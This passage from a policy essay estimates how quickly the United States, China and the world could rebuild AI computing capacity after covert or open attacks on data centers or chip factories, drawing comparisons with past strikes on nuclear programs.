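If an attack destroys every installed chip but the factories stay on trend, these additions make up the whole stock. They equal *S* when 2^(*t*/*T*) = 2, so the world regains its old stock after one doubling time, at *t* = *T*.

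Epoch AI's latest estimate, published on October 29, 2026, is that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. That figure covers only new chips, but under steady exponential growth the total stock rises at the same rate. In practice the stock has grown faster, because sales surged in 2023. In January, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The doubling time for the stock is therefore seven to nine months, and the rest of the arithmetic uses nine.

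After those nine months the world would have *S* instead of 2*S*, putting it nine months behind. The delay would then shrink quickly, because the number of lost chips is fixed while output keeps growing. After 18 months the stock would be 3*S* instead of 4*S*, a delay of less than four months. After 27 months the delay would be under two months, though the work the missing chips would have done is lost for good.

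A partial loss takes less time to repair. If the attack destroys a share *f* of the stock, recovery takes *T* × log₂(1 + *f*). Replacing the 44 percent at the 86 sites would take less than five months.

All of this depends on the factories. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a year's output at the current rate is ln 2.5, or about 92 percent, of the stock. If output stops growing on the day of the attack, replacing the whole stock takes 1 ÷ 0.92 years, or about 13 months. The other rows are calculated the same way.

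| Chip output after the attack | Time to regain the old stock |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| Stalls at today's rate | 13 months |
| Falls by half and stays there | 26 months |
| Falls by 90 percent for three years, then returns to today's rate | 3 years 9 months |
| Falls by 90 percent and stays there | 11 years |

Losing the factories thus matters much more than losing the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American AI companies rely so heavily on Taiwan's suppliers that fighting over the island would threaten their future. Chip output could also stall without any damage to the factories if China withheld materials or investors stopped paying for new data centers.

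The calculation leaves out installation time. A chip may not be used until three to six months after it is sold, and a large data center takes up to two years to build. The construction time matters only if the attack also destroys sites still under construction, because the trend already includes new buildings for new chips.

### What survives the loss of hardware

AI chips are comparable to centrifuges, and a trained model is comparable to enriched uranium, because the work that went into producing it doesn't have to be repeated. When Iran lost its known centrifuge plants in June 2025, it may still have held uranium enriched to 60 percent, which had already undergone about 97 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. An AI developer that lost its data centers would likewise keep any model it had copied elsewhere. It could also copy that model again at almost no cost, which is impossible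 with uranium.

A model still needs chips to run after it has been trained, whereas a weapon needs no centrifuges once its uranium is enriched. A developer with a few surviving servers could use the model to answer some questions or write some code, but could not run the huge number of copies needed for fast automated research or train a much larger successor. Whether the surviving model is dangerous by itself depends on how far the project had gone, so an early attack would leave a less capable model behind than a late one.

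Methods and staff also survive an attack on compute. After the 1981 strike on its reactor, Iraq still had its scientists but lost France as a supplier, and the scientists spent the next ten years learning to enrich uranium. AI engineers would be rebuilding something they already knew how to build, more like the Iranians at Natanz, who replaced about 1,000 centrifuges within months.

Developers would also need less hardware than before to do the same work, because methods keep improving. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given result each year. A developer that had regained half its chips a year after the attack could then do as much as it could just before the attack. This overstates the recovery somewhat, because researchers need chips to test new methods, so losing chips would also slow the improvement in methods.

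### Whether the United States and China could deny each other AI

The United States and China would recover at very different speeds. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of all the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If the United States lost all its AI compute and kept its usual share of new chips, it would recover in the nine months calculated above. If it bought the world's entire output, it would recover in seven months.

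China could not count on buying foreign chips, especially not from the country that had just bombed it. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, which accounts for some 60 percent of the world total. Huawei's share is therefore about 2.4 percent. Replacing China's 10 percent of the world's stock from Huawei alone would take about four and a half years if Huawei's output stayed constant, or a little under two years if it grew as fast as the world's. Other Chinese chipmakers would shorten this, but a shortage of the high-speed memory that AI chips need could lengthen it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

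An attacker would struggle to find all of China's chips. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. By their estimate for Horinger, the three sites together hold perhaps 5 percent of the country's compute, so the rest must be spread over many smaller sites. Some of the chips are also contraband. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024.

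China would find it harder still to deny AI to the United States, because it would have to reach far more compute on the other side of an ocean. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If an attack destroyed four-fifths of American compute, the remaining fifth would be about 14 percent of the world total before the attack. The US government could seize all of it and give whichever developer mattered most roughly what OpenAI had before. That would shut down most of the country's cloud services, which a government at war might accept. Saddam was similarly willing to seize safeguarded fuel for a bomb once he expected a war.

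Losing Taiwan's factories would set the United States back for much longer, but China would suffer too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* rates China as 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions, though this covers the whole economy and not just AI.

Quantitative modeling of strikes on both countries' compute generally gives delays of one to five years, assuming that the target keeps building as fast as it can. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence gain at most three years. Handing the surviving chips to one developer cancels much of the delay. Destroying production gains the most time early on, when little of the eventual stock exists, but that is also when a government has the least evidence that the danger is real. Fuhrmann and Kreps found a similar pattern in attacks on nuclear programs.

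Either country could thus delay the other, and the United States could probably delay China for longer. To stop the other permanently, either would have to keep striking, which would mean a continuing war, or win the kind of access that inspectors had in Iraq after 1991. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotaging a destabilizing project as relatively easy, which may be true of a single training run, but the arithmetic does not support it for a country's whole AI effort.

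### A hidden attack on one project

If one great power secretly sabotaged the other's leading AI project and delayed it by a few months, the developer would probably suspect its own software first, as Iran suspected its engineers. It would think of sabotage sooner than Iran did, though, because rivals now discuss it openly. It would then go back to a saved copy, move to other machines and spend more on security. It could rent those machines. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of a rival's data center, Colossus 1, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

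An AI project would almost certainly continue after a hidden attack, because no such attack on record ended a nuclear program, and AI developers can recover more easily than Iran could. Retaliation would probably be covert, or take the form of sanctions and criminal charges. This second prediction is less certain because, although most victims of cyberattacks have responded mildly, few of them lost anything their governments thought vital.

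Iran's behavior in April 2021 is the best reason to expect a stronger reaction to an attack on AI compute. Nobody had claimed responsibility for the explosion at Natanz, yet within two days Iran had blamed Israel and announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent. A government that already believed the AI race would decide its future might not wait for proof either. It could give its AI project emergency powers and money, and the attacker would then have gained a few months but face a faster rival.

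### An open strike on one state's sites

If China openly destroyed many American data centers, or the United States destroyed China's, military retaliation would be very likely. The attack would hit the homeland of a nuclear power and kill civilians. Because it would be open, the attacker could not make restraint easier by staying silent, as Israel did for Assad after bombing Syria's reactor in 2007. The first targets would probably be the forces that carried out the strike and the attacker's own data centers. Whether the fighting would stay limited is much harder to predict. Iran responded to the bombing of three of its nuclear sites in 2025 with a single announced salvo, but no nuclear-armed state has ever had to decide how to respond to an attack like that.

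The target would probably also rebuild, under closer state control and at sites harder to destroy. Rebuilding is fairly likely for the United States as long as its suppliers can deliver, and less likely for China, whose own factories could not soon replace what it had lost. A smaller country that only hosts American data centers would have fewer ways to retaliate, and the Gulf states' mild response to the loss of Amazon's sites is a better guide to how it would react.

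The main evidence against a quick recovery is that Iran has not visibly repaired its enrichment plants, probably because it expects another attack. A data center takes longer to build than to destroy, and its heat makes it hard to hide. If the attacker could keep striking, private investors would stop funding new data centers, and a government might decide that negotiating was better than building more that would be destroyed. Fear of nuclear war would also push the government to negotiate. But repeated strikes would also give a nuclear power more reason to escalate.

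### The destruction of compute worldwide

The nuclear record has nothing comparable to the destruction of most AI chips everywhere. Every victim in that record fell behind its rivals, but in this case the rivals would lose their hardware at the same time. The damage to banking, commerce and communications would spread much further than the damage from the closing of Hormuz did. Governments would probably try to identify whoever was responsible and destroy their ability to do it again, and war would be likely if a state had done it.

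The stock of AI chips would return in nine to thirteen months if the factories survived. Everyone would know this, so control of new chips would matter even more than before. The United States, China and others would probably seize or ration what their factories made, and seizing Taiwan would become more tempting. The knowledge would almost certainly survive, because too many copies exist and too many people have learned it. The forecast of a second race is much weaker, because it rests mostly on incentives and is otherwise supported only by the general persistence of attacked programs.

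Governments might instead agree not to rebuild the most dangerous part. Before such an attack, the leading state would have to give up its advantage to stop. Afterward, it would already have lost its lead in hardware, and the few new chips would come from a small number of factories, where they could be counted as they left. If the factories were gone as well, negotiators would have years instead of months. An agreement would be most likely if governments blamed AI itself for the disaster, and least likely if they blamed each other.
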